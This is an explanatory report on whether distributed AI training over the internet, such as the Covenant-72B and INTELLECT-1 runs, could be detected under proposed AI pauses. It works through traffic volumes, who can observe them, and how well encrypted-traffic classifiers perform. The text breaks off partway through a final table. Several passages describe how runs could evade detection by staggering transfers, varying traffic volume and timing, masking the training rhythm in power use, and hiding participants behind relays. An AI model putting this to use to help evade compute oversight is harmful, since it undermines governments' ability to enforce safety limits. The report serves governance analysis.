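# Can Distributed AI Training Over the Internet Be Detected? Network Traffic, Payments and Public Traces

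## What is training over the internet, and why would a pause need to find it?

Distributed training over the internet means training one AI model on machines in many places that exchange their results over ordinary internet connections. Developers normally train a large model in a single data centre, and proposals to pause AI development rely on this, because a government can look for the data centre to learn who is training a large model. Since 2024, start-ups and volunteer networks have trained moderately sized models over the internet instead. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial systems, but some of the training runs come close to the limits that one detailed pause proposal would set.

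### Why training normally happens in one place

A training run begins with a model whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up, are random. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change each parameter so that the model would have predicted that text slightly better, and make the change. Researchers measure the size of a run by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, across all steps.

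A single chip would take too long to finish a large training run, so thousands of chips each process part of every batch. After each step they have to pool their results, because otherwise every chip would be improving a slightly different model. Inside a data centre, short and very fast cables carry this traffic several times a second. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI (an organisation that tracks the computing behind AI), explained in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that every connection the data passes through adds a delay, and that over long distances even the speed of light starts to matter.

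Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train a large model over home internet connections. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 steps to train. At a typical home upload speed of about 60 megabits per second, pooling the results of one step would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

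### Letting each site work alone for longer

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues published a method called DiLoCo, which most of the later internet runs build on. Each node (one site or server in the run) holds a complete copy of the model and trains it alone, on its own share of the data, for many steps. The node's update is the parameters it ended with minus the parameters it started with. The nodes average their updates, add a scaled version of the average to the shared model, and start the next round from there.

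The calculation differs slightly from a data centre's, since each node works for a while without the others' corrections. According to Epoch AI, Douillard and colleagues could let nodes take up to 500 steps per round, cutting traffic by a factor of 500 with only a slight drop in quality. That alone would still leave the DeepSeek-V3 example at about ten years, so developers also compress the updates, either by storing each number less precisely or by sending only the largest changes. INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained in 2024, combined 100 steps per round with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones. Its nodes computed for about 38 minutes and then exchanged updates for about seven, a pattern that matters for detecting training from network traffic.

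Training becomes less efficient as the number of nodes grows. Going from one node to eight reduces quality about as much as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI's extrapolation to 10,000 nodes suggests that such a run would need about six times the FLOP of a centralised one. That figure is a rough guide at best, because researchers measured the trend on only a handful of nodes.

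Two variations let a wider range of hardware take part. Some developers split the model so that each node holds only a few layers and can be as small as a single chip. Others distribute reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model produces many attempts at a task and the developer reinforces the better ones. Producing the attempts takes much of the computing but little coordination, and Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to produce them in a run called INTELLECT-2.

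### How large internet runs have become

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet training runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less computing than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing used in internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold a year for frontier models. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts the trends will last that long, because somebody would have to assemble the hardware. For comparison, it estimated that Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, and that an AI network with as much money in it as Bitcoin's could reach about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

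The best-known run since then is Covenant-72B, which its developer, Covenant AI, announced on 10 March 2026. According to a vendor's blog post, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), more than 70 independent participants trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and it scored about as well on a standard knowledge test as Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B. The newsletter *ImportAI 449* gives about 20 participants with eight Nvidia B200 chips each. The counts may differ because participants came and went.

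A common rule of thumb estimates a training run's FLOP as six times its parameters times its tokens. This matches Epoch AI's figure for INTELLECT-1 and gives about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP for Covenant-72B. That is within the range Epoch AI had already given, so although Covenant-72B was the largest internet run by a wide margin in parameters, it probably wasn't in computing.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Computing |
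|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | about 1.1 trillion | about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | about 1.1 billion | about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

No project appears to have announced a completed run with more computing since, though several have announced models with more parameters. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz calls that model's training the largest run over the open internet, but his company, Macrocosmos, stopped it after two days because of the cost. By the same rule of thumb, it used about 1/700 as much computing as Covenant-72B. In *Bittensor This Week*, Victor reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four nodes but does not say how long it ran.

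Covenant AI has left Bittensor, the blockchain network where it had recruited its participants, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*. The successor project on Bittensor has announced a run with a trillion parameters. So far it has released a finished 10-billion-parameter model, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* lists a larger model whose weights are still random numbers.

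The internet side of Epoch AI's comparison has barely changed since March, nearly seven months ago. At a growth rate of 20 times a year, it should double about every twelve weeks. Either growth has slowed, it comes in jumps, or someone has done a larger training run without disclosing it.

### Two proposals for a pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described the looser of the two proposals in *d/acc* (2025). He would first try legal liability for the harm that AI systems cause. If that proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to buy time to prepare. Governments could register AI hardware and verify its location. A more elaborate version would put a trusted chip into every industrial-scale AI machine, and the machine would keep running only if it received signatures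 each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for all machines or none, so nobody could quietly exempt a favoured user.

Buterin deliberately leaves out consumer hardware because he does not want kill switches in people's laptops. He also says the scheme has holes and is a stopgap, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now.

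The second proposal is a full draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic if anyone builds it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want a coalition led by the United States and China to set these limits:

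- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance and take place under monitoring. Smaller runs are free.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep the open models they already have.
- Within 120 days, every state moves all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and registers them. An H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

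The limits count operations because nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows how many operations would produce a dangerous system either, which is why the ban begins below the level of current leading models. A run at 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars. The draft is far from adoption. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026), the version in conference proceedings, still finds no political will for it.

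Covenant-72B should be compared with these limits rather than with frontier runs a thousand times larger. It would have needed advance approval under the treaty, and a run about twice its size would have been illegal.

### Why small sites are the hard case

Buterin's scheme leaves 1 to 10% of the world's computing running. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, so about 160,000 to 1.6 million would remain. This conversion is loose, because Buterin refers to all available computing. The largest single data centre at the time held about 300,000. The remaining machines would matter little for training if they could work only on separate small jobs, but DiLoCo and its successors make it possible, in principle, to pool some of them. Pooling them would still be very hard, and a scheme meant only to slow the frontier can work even if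 some training evades it.

MIRI's treaty can tolerate less leakage, since it is meant to stop every dangerous run everywhere. Its registration threshold works well against a single small cluster. Sixteen H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP even at full rated speed, which real chips don't sustain. But when many small sites share one run, the training time falls as sites join, while each site stays below the threshold.

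Scher and colleagues anticipated this. Their definition of a cluster also covers chips "networked to perform workloads together", however far apart they are, so the treaty already forbids such a run. But the ban is hard to enforce. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that if inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger. MIRI has since proposed a limit on memory as well, to make such a run more expensive and easier to notice. It also concedes, in discussing the thresholds, that inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s.

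Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, told Transformer that such fears are overstated because only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train frontier models, even across several locations, and a government can follow their chip purchases. This is a good argument about frontier models, but it is much weaker for a treaty whose ban begins at a run costing about a million dollars, because far more than a dozen organisations have that much money. How much small sites matter therefore depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs, and that amount is falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year.

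### Three kinds of run, four traces

Earlier work sorts these runs by who takes part. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates runs that one organisation coordinates across its own sites from runs that a community carries out with no central coordinator. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction. For detection, it is more useful to sort runs by how much the people behind them want outsiders to know.

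An **open run** recruits participants publicly and publishes its progress or results. Covenant-72B is the clear example. Such a run is easy to find but may be difficult to stop. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network with no central coordinator would have no obvious off-switch, though they note that no training network had fully eliminated central coordination by 2025.

A **private run** is carried out by one organisation or closed group that publishes nothing about it. Epoch AI's growth curve is based on what developers have disclosed, so it cannot include such runs. Orion-100B falls between the two kinds, because Macrocosmos rented the machines itself and then published the result.

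A **state-backed run** is a private run under a government's protection, so local network operators, banks and inspectors may be unable or unwilling to report it. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects governments to exempt them from any safety rule. Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet but could in the future.

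Outsiders could look for four kinds of trace from any of these. Nodes have to exchange updates, so network operators between them can record when they connect and how much data they move. People who supply hardware usually want to be paid, and the payments may show up in bank or rental company records or on a public blockchain. Open runs advertise for participants and often show their progress on a public web page. Outsiders can use the files and descriptions that come with a published model to estimate how much computing went into it and sometimes to work out how the developers trained it.

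## What traffic does a training run send?

Traffic is the only one of the four traces that every run over the internet has to leave. A developer can avoid paying strangers, recruiting in public or publishing the model, but nodes that never exchange data are training separate models. The amount of traffic depends on a few quantities that developers of open runs usually publish, so anyone can estimate it with a short calculation.

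### From model size to megabits

When each node holds a full copy of the model, as in DiLoCo, its update contains one number per parameter. Compression reduces how many of these numbers the node sends, or how many bits each one takes:

**bits per update = parameters × share of values sent × bits per value**

The share of values sent is 1 if the node sends everything. The bits per value cover the number itself and, if the node sends only some of the values, a label showing which parameter the number belongs to. The label can take more space than the number. The average upload rate follows:

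**average rate = bits per update ÷ length of round**

The length of a round is the computing time plus the exchange time. The average traffic rate over a round doesn't show how the rate varies within it. A node that sends its update in one burst sends much faster than the average for a minute or two and almost nothing for the rest of the round.

A small experiment shows how much developers can reduce this traffic. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, trained a model with 512 million parameters on eight nodes. With the ordinary data-centre method, each node sent about 1 GB after each of 2,445 steps, or about 2.5 TB in total. With their method, SparseLoCo, each node worked alone for 15 steps at a time, then sent about 3% of the values at 2 bits each, plus labels identifying those values. Each node sent 17 MB per round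 and 2.8 GB over the whole run, nearly 900 times less. The final loss, a measure of prediction error, was 2.70 with SparseLoCo and 2.69 with the ordinary method.

### Covenant-72B worked through

Covenant AI used SparseLoCo for Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion parameters. A full update at the usual 32 bits per value would be 291 GB. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, explain how they shrank it. Each node divides its update into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest in each block, or 1 value in 64. It rounds each of these to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits. The label takes 12 bits, because 12 bits are enough to number 4,096 positions. The total is 14 bits per value:

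72.7 billion × 1/64 × 14 bits ≈ 15.9 billion bits ≈ 2 GB

This is about 146 times smaller than the full update, which matches the ratio Lidin and colleagues report. The node stores the values it leaves out, scales them down by 5% and adds them to its next update, so a small change that keeps pointing in the same direction is eventually sent.

Each node also needs the other nodes' updates. An average of 16.9 nodes contributed to each round, so a contributing node downloads about 32 GB to get them all. This download grows with the number of contributing nodes, while the node's upload stays the same. With 100 contributing nodes, each would have to download nearly 200 GB per round.

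Lidin and colleagues fixed the computing phase at 20 minutes and report that the exchange took 70 seconds on average, which gives 68 rounds a day. A node would therefore upload about 135 GB and download a little over 2 TB a day, an average of about 12.5 Mb/s up and 200 Mb/s down. That average upload would fit within the 60 Mb/s of a typical home connection, although sites with eight B200 chips each are not typical homes. The run lasted 6,190 rounds, or about three months at this pace without interruptions. A node that stayed for the whole run would have uploaded about 12 TB and downloaded nearly 200 TB.

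The training text adds very little to this traffic. Each node processed about 12 million tokens per round, which is less than 50 MB at four bytes per token. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted an update each round, and a scoring mechanism selected 16.9 of the updates. Nodes whose updates were not selected uploaded just as much as the others, and they still had to download the selected updates to keep their copies of the model current.

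### The published speeds do not fit

Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange takes 70 seconds on nodes that do not exceed 500 Mb/s of download and 110 Mb/s of upload. These figures can't all be right. Uploading one 2 GB update at 110 Mb/s takes about 145 seconds, about twice the reported time for the whole exchange, and downloading the other updates at 500 Mb/s takes more than eight minutes.

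Better compression would not close the gap. Even with the shortest possible labels, which would cut each value from 14 bits to about 9.4, the upload would take 97 seconds. At least in the procedure that Lidin and colleagues describe, the nodes also could not have transferred the data during the computing phase, because an update does not exist until computing ends and the next round starts from the average of all the updates.

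Sarfi and colleagues' paper also reports the 70 seconds, as a measurement from a test of a 70-billion-parameter model with 20 nodes. The reported time for a smaller test has the same problem. Both teams report an average exchange of 12 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model, but the upload alone would take 16 seconds at Covenant-72B's compression and 110 Mb/s. Sarfi and colleagues revised their paper in July 2026 but did not change these figures.

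A units error might explain the mismatch, though neither paper confirms one. If the speeds were in megabytes per second rather than megabits, the upload would take about 18 seconds and the download about 63, which is roughly right, especially if the two overlapped.

The traffic looks different depending on whether the 70-second exchange time or the speed limits are correct. If the exchange took 70 seconds, each node downloaded at 3.6 Gb/s or more throughout, a very conspicuous burst for a small site. If the speed limits are correct, the exchange took roughly 8 to 11 minutes, the chips spent only about two-thirds of their time computing (Lidin and colleagues report 94.5%), and the daily download was closer to 1.5 TB. The update size, and so the volume per round, is the same in both cases.

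### INTELLECT-1 sent more with a smaller model

INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters, about a seventh as many as Covenant-72B. Its updates were still five times as large, at 10 GB each, because its nodes sent every value, using 8 bits for each.

INTELLECT-1's nodes also combined their updates differently. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a ring in which each node passes data to the next. The nodes cut the update into pieces and send the pieces round the ring twice, first to add them up and then to distribute the totals. Each node sends almost twice the size of an update, and receives as much, however many nodes there are. For INTELLECT-1 that is nearly 20 GB each way.

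The nodes exchanged data after every 38 minutes of computing. The median exchange took 103 seconds when all the nodes were in the United States, 382 seconds with nodes in the United States and Europe, and 469 seconds when the run also included Asia. Some of the global exchanges took up to twice as long as the median. Moving 20 GB requires about 340 Mb/s over 469 seconds and about 1.5 Gb/s over 103 seconds, which is consistent with the reported connection speeds of 500 Mb/s to 4 Gb/s between nodes.

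In the global configuration, a node would have sent about 600 GB a day and received about the same. The model was much smaller than Covenant-72B, but each node would have uploaded more than four times as much per day as a Covenant-72B node. It would have downloaded less than a third as much. The run lasted 42 days.

INTELLECT-1's nodes also sent traffic between exchanges. Every two seconds each node sent a short signal to show that it was still running, and a background process kept measuring the speed of the connections. When a new node joined, the rest of the run paused for 30 to 60 minutes while the new node copied the current state of the model from another node.

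### Runs that split the model

The formula above does not apply when developers split the model between nodes. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Macrocosmos, describes such a design. Each node sends its intermediate results to the node that has the next part of the model, and corrections then flow back the other way.

Here the traffic depends on how many tokens pass through and not on how many parameters there are. For every token, a node sends one number for each unit of the model's width, the length of the list of numbers by which the model represents a token between layers:

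**average rate = tokens per second × width × bits per number**

Covenant-72B has a width of 8,192, and each of its nodes processed nearly 10,000 tokens per second. If developers split a model like that between sites and kept the same pace with 16-bit numbers, about 1.3 Gb/s of intermediate results would cross each split in each direction throughout the run. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis Research, a start-up that trains split models, has compressed these results by up to 100 times. That would cut the rate to about 13 Mb/s, almost the same as the average upload of a Covenant-72B node. Pluralis demonstrated the method on models of about 8 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have shown that so much compression works on a far larger one.

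Larger models suit this design better. Doubling a model's width doubles the traffic but roughly quadruples the computation, so each site spends a smaller share of its time waiting for data.

When a model is split into parts, the traffic has no long quiet phase, because every batch has to pass through all the parts. Training is also more sensitive to delay than when full copies of the model are used. *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic* (Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues, 2025), an expired working draft by Huawei engineers for the body that sets internet standards, estimates that training with full copies can tolerate delays of several hundred milliseconds. It puts the limit at tens of milliseconds for models split by layers and tens of microseconds when the individual layers are split as well, which rules out splitting layers between distant sites.

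### Reinforcement learning runs

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) updated the model only on one trusted cluster. The outside nodes only used the latest version to answer maths and coding problems. Producing these answers took about 4.5 times as much computing as updating the model.

These nodes therefore downloaded whole models and uploaded text. Each new version of the model was 62 GB, about what the formula gives for 32 billion parameters at 16 bits, and took an average of 14 minutes to reach all the nodes, at about 590 Mb/s. A batch contained 4,096 answers, and the longest target length was 10,000 tokens. At four bytes per token, a full batch is at most about 160 MB of text, split between all the nodes, so a node would download hundreds or thousands of times as much as it uploaded.

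Jaghouar and colleagues did not use fixed rounds. In their experiment with shorter answers, enough checked answers for a batch were available 22 minutes after a new version of the model went out. In the one with longer answers, this took 29 minutes. If a new version went out about every half hour, a node that fetched all of them would download about 3 TB a day.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes another way to do reinforcement learning, in which several sites each train their own copy of the model and exchange updates, as in Covenant-72B. For a model with about 7.6 billion parameters, each site sent about 5% of the values. The update was 2.39 GB, compared with 30.46 GB for a full one. By the formula, that is about 48 bits per value, including 32 for the number itself. Each site then received one combined update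 of about the same size instead of one from every other site, so its download did not grow with the number of sites as it did for Covenant-72B.

| Run | Each node sends | Each node receives | Rhythm | Other end of the connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 2 GB per round | about 32 GB per round | 20 min computing, 70 s exchange (disputed above) | commercial cloud storage |
| INTELLECT-1 | nearly 20 GB per round | nearly 20 GB per round | 38 min computing, about 8 min exchange | other nodes, over an encrypted network |
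| INTELLECT-2, answer-producing nodes | megabytes of text | 62 GB per version | 22 to 29 min to fill a batch | relay servers and remote storage |

### Who each node connects to

Fressancourt and colleagues describe the traffic of distributed AI systems as an on-off pattern with a few large flows that start together. INTELLECT-1 comes closest to this pattern. Its nodes were arranged in a ring, and each exchanged updates mainly with its neighbours over a virtual private network, which encrypts the traffic. The software ordered the ring to avoid slow connections, so a node's neighbours could change during the run.

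Covenant-72B's nodes did not need to contact one another. Each participant uploaded its updates to its own storage space at Cloudflare, a large commercial hosting company, and gave the others permission to read them. Once the scoring mechanism had picked the best updates, every node downloaded them from there. A flow record (the log entry that gives a connection's endpoints, time and volume) made near one of these nodes would show large transfers to and from Cloudflare, but nothing to link that node to the other participants. All the synchronised traffic in this run was between individual nodes and Cloudflare, so Cloudflare is in a much better position than any network operator to see the whole group.

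Covenant AI made this choice because uploads were quick, with each node sending its update only once, and Cloudflare has plenty of capacity to distribute the updates. The storage also allowed the scoring mechanism to check updates before anyone used them.

INTELLECT-2 used relay servers to pass on copies of the model, and its nodes did not see one another's addresses. Prime Intellect considered letting nodes pass the model to each other directly, but this would have exposed their addresses to anyone in the pool who wanted to knock them offline. In both runs, ordinary engineering and security concerns led to a design that hides the participants from each other and partly from outside observers, so such a design is not in itself a sign that someone is trying to hide.

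### What stays the same across designs

In general, a training run over the internet has to move a lot of data for weeks or months, and its nodes have to keep to some shared rhythm. Developers choose nearly everything else about the traffic, including how long the rounds are, whether data moves in bursts, whether a node mostly uploads or downloads, and who is at the other end of the connection.

Developers choose how long each round lasts. In *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an early open-source version of DiLoCo, four nodes worked alone for about 67.5 minutes between exchanges, more than three times as long as in Covenant-72B's training run. Developers can also choose how large the bursts are. Sarfi and colleagues tested a version of their method in which nodes exchange one third of the model at a time, at staggered moments. The largest single transfer fell to a third of its former size, while total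 traffic stayed the same and the model was just as good. Developers have a reason to do this even if they aren't trying to avoid detection, because it shortens the time that chips spend waiting.

Longer rounds may not reduce total traffic, because Sarfi and colleagues' results suggest that model quality suffers unless each update also gets bigger. They trained their 512-million-parameter model with different round lengths and different shares of values sent. The model performed best when nodes sent about 3% of the values with 15 steps per round, about 12.5% with 50 steps, and 25% with 100 steps. That is 0.2 to 0.25% of the values per step in all three cases, so at least in this experiment, longer rounds moved roughly the same amount of data in fewer and larger bursts.

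That isn't a hard minimum. The experiment used tiny models and only a few settings, and Covenant-72B sent about 0.05% of its values per step yet was about as capable as a centrally trained model of similar size. But cutting traffic did make the model worse in Sarfi and colleagues' tests. At 100 steps per round, sending 3% of the values instead of 25% raised the loss from 2.82 to 2.96. A developer who wants less traffic has to accept a worse model or use more computing to make up for it.

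Traffic also grows with the size of the model. Covenant-72B's successor project on Bittensor has announced a trillion-parameter run. With the same compression as Covenant-72B, each update would be about 27 GB, and each of 17 contributing nodes would download more than 400 GB per round. Splitting the model across nodes can lower a node's traffic, because a small node that handles few tokens also sends little, but the run then needs more nodes to finish in the same time.

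Nodes can share a rhythm without keeping exactly the same timing. INTELLECT-2's nodes worked at their own pace, and those with faster chips or better connections started and finished earlier. But they all had to fetch new versions of the model from the same source. The relay servers kept only the latest five versions, and Prime Intellect usually rejected answers from an outdated one. In preliminary tests on a much smaller model, training worked as well as usual with answers from up to four versions back. A node in such a run can therefore lag by an hour or more, but it still has to follow the schedule.

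## Can that traffic be recognised from outside?

Encryption hides what the nodes of a training run send each other, but not how much they send, when they send it or which addresses they connect to. Whether this is enough to pick a run out of ordinary traffic depends on where the observer sits and how well software can classify encrypted traffic, but the biggest difficulty is that training runs are rare.

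### What encryption leaves visible

Data crosses the internet in packets of up to about 1,500 bytes. Storing every packet would cost far too much, so network equipment groups packets into flows and keeps only a flow record for each. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning (2026)* treats a flow as one conversation between two endpoints. The equipment identifies each flow by its two addresses, two port numbers (which often indicate the type of service) and protocol.

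*When Handshakes Go Dark* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists what an observer can still read under each common form of encryption. TLS 1.2, an older standard for securing web connections, leaves the requested server's name and certificate readable. TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate but normally leaves the name readable. An extension called Encrypted Client Hello hides the name as well. In all these cases, the observer can see each packet's addresses, length, direction and timing.

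*One Task to Rule Them All* (Akbari, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that network providers' standard way to classify traffic is by server name, and that some people worry the providers' systems would stop working if most connections hid these names. For a node in Covenant-72B, the name would point to Cloudflare's storage service, which many unrelated businesses also use. If the name also included the customer's account, as storage services' server names often do, it would reveal much more.

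### Who sees what

**The access provider** sells the site its internet connection. It can see all the customer's flows in both directions, and it knows the customer's name and street address. If a Covenant-72B node were on its network, the provider's records would show a large upload to Cloudflare and a much larger download from it, 68 times a day. But the run's other nodes could all have been on different networks, so the provider would not see them uploading in the same few minutes, which distinguishes a training run from, say, a company that backs up its files every 20 minutes.

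**Backbone operators and exchange points** carry traffic between networks, so they could see several nodes at once. *Lossy Compression of Network Feature Data (2026)* describes how core network operators work from statistical summaries, because they handle many gigabits per second and the contents are usually encrypted. Many record only a sample of packets, but this matters little here. A 2 GB update takes about 1.3 million packets, so a sample of one in a thousand would still include about 1,300 of them.

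These operators also can't tell which subscriber is using an address, and they see only the traffic that crosses their own equipment. Large hosting companies often connect directly to access providers, so a node's uploads to Cloudflare might never pass through an exchange point.

**The cloud storage operator** has the fullest view of a run like Covenant-72B. Cloudflare's logs could show about two dozen accounts, each writing a 2 GB file roughly every 21 minutes and then reading most of the others' files. Together, the accounts download nearly 800 GB per round, or more than 50 TB a day. The read permissions that the participants gave one another also link the accounts, even without traffic data. Probably few other customers behave like this, although nobody seems to have counted. The operator also holds the files, so it could examine an update directly if the law and its contracts allowed.

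Cloudflare would have seen much less of INTELLECT-1, because its nodes passed their updates to one another. In other designs, some nodes combine results or coordinate the others. Fressancourt and colleagues note that these nodes tend to concentrate traffic, so whoever hosts one can see much of the run.

**The VPN operator** sees roughly what the access provider would otherwise have seen, including the customer's address and the destinations, if it relays the traffic through its own servers. The access provider then sees a single connection to the operator, with the volume and timing almost unchanged. Some VPN software instead connects its users' machines directly, so the access provider can see the addresses at the other end. If INTELLECT-1's private network worked this way, one node's flow records would have shown the addresses of its neighbours in the ring.

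### Classifiers do much worse outside the laboratory

Researchers have built many programs that guess which website or application produced an encrypted connection. They train a model on labelled traffic and test it on connections it has not seen. Published accuracy is often above 95%, but several recent papers show that flawed tests account for much of that accuracy.

Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, retested models whose developers had claimed up to 98% accuracy. Most had split their data by packet, so packets from the same connection ended up in both the training set and the test set. The models could then recognise the connection, for example from packet header counters that change little between packets, without learning anything about the website. When Zhao and colleagues kept all packets from each connection in the same set, accuracy in telling 120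 websites apart barely reached 40%. A much simpler classifier matched or outperformed the large models.

The data caused problems too. Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined four datasets that researchers commonly use to test classifiers of encrypted traffic, and found that 70% to 99% of the sessions were not encrypted. In a dataset meant to represent Tor, a network that hides its users' identities, 89% were unencrypted. By comparison, more than 93% of pages loaded in Google's Chrome browser in October 2024 were encrypted.

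Akbari and colleagues tested how well traffic classifiers work on a network other than the one they were trained on. They used real traffic from October 2021, one set from a Czech network with half a million users and the other collected by the telecoms company Orange on a network in another country. They kept the 25 services that appeared most often in both sets, and gave their models only the size, direction and timing of the first 30 packets that carried data. The two best models, trained on the Czech traffic, identified the right service for 91% and 93% of connections on that network. On the Orange traffic their accuracy fell to 28% and 23%, while the best earlier method reached 35%. Random guessing would give 4%. Both sets came from the same month, so the drop came from the change of network, not the passage of time.

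Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging recent results in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*. They did keep connections separate, and they tested a classifier trained in one region of China on traffic from two cities without retraining it. It classified 96% of connections correctly in Beijing and 88% in Xi'an.

Two of their other results make this less useful for finding training runs. On a public dataset, scrambling the contents of the first packet cut accuracy from 90% to 61%, while scrambling the other four packets cut it only to 89%. So the classifier relied mostly on the readable part of the opening exchange, which helps identify the service at the other end. For a Covenant-72B node, that service would be Cloudflare. On Tor traffic, which conceals more, no method came close to recognising applications reliably.

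Liu and colleagues also tested the classifier on industrial traffic from 165 applications, and it identified 94.5% of connections correctly. But it scored only 51% on macro-F1, which weights every application equally, however rare. It handled the common applications well but many of the rare ones badly, and a training run would be among the rarest things on any network.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to finding a training run, which is a different task. Akbari and colleagues' models looked at no more than about 45 KB of each connection, and in the Czech data half of those recordings covered 125 milliseconds or less. An operator looking for a run would look for gigabytes moving on a schedule for weeks. Such a crude signal might carry over to a different network better than the fine detail that distinguishes websites, but it might also match many backups, security cameras and file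 transfers.

### Nobody seems to have tested this on AI training

Researchers have tried to detect hidden cryptocurrency mining from its traffic, but no published study appears to have tried to detect AI training over the internet from flow records. The closest is probably *FLARE (2025)*, which studies federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data and exchange updates. In the study, an eavesdropper records a device's wireless traffic and tries to work out what type of model it is training. One common type of image model produced occasional large bursts, while a type often used for sequences produced a more regular pattern. This supports the idea that training traffic has a recognisable rhythm, but it doesn't show that anyone could find that rhythm among millions of internet lines.

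There is better evidence that training can be recognised from a data centre's electricity use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the repeating steps of training in that use. On simulated power data, their detection method caught at least 96% of training runs that made no attempt to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Of eight ways an operator might try to hide training, only one worked. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, hiding this way took 93 to 267% more computing to reach the same quality.

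Recognising training over the internet is harder than the problem Kimpson and colleagues study. They assume a meter on a known site and an operator who has declared what the site does. They can also observe thousands of steps a day, whereas Covenant-72B had only 68 rounds a day. Their work still suggests that longer observation helps a great deal and that hiding a rhythm can take a lot of resources.

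*Beyond Training (2026)*, however, says that newer methods can make a node's computing and bandwidth "indistinguishable from non-AI workloads". This claim summarises earlier work, and the paper includes no measurements of its own to support it.

### Rahman's verdict on traffic monitoring

The most detailed assessment is *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) by Robi Rahman, a researcher at MIRI. Rahman assumes that developers keep every site below the treaty's registration threshold and that a government is looking for them. Rahman rates the effectiveness of monitoring internet traffic as "very low" against both states and non-state groups, and recommends against it.

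Rahman argues that monitors could see only the volume and routing of the traffic, because it would be encrypted. He estimates that a run above 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the treaty's limit, would need less than 40 Mb/s per node, while the average US household connection offers 310 Mb/s down and 57 Mb/s up. A site with spare capacity could also vary the volume and timing of its traffic without slowing the training. Rahman says more research is needed to find out whether any detection method is feasible, but thinks the people trying to hide have the advantage.

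If the rating is right, it is a serious problem for a pause. Rahman also argues that heat and electricity use would not reveal a cluster split into small enough sites, which would leave governments dependent on network monitoring and on people who see the equipment.

However, the rating is a judgement, as Rahman did not build a detector or measure any traffic. The paper's simulator bases its efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters, and extends them to models 10 to 300 times larger. Its level of compression does come from a large run, Covenant-72B.

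Open runs have used considerably more than 40 Mb/s:

| Run | Average upload per node | Average download per node |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, global configuration | about 55 Mb/s | about 55 Mb/s |
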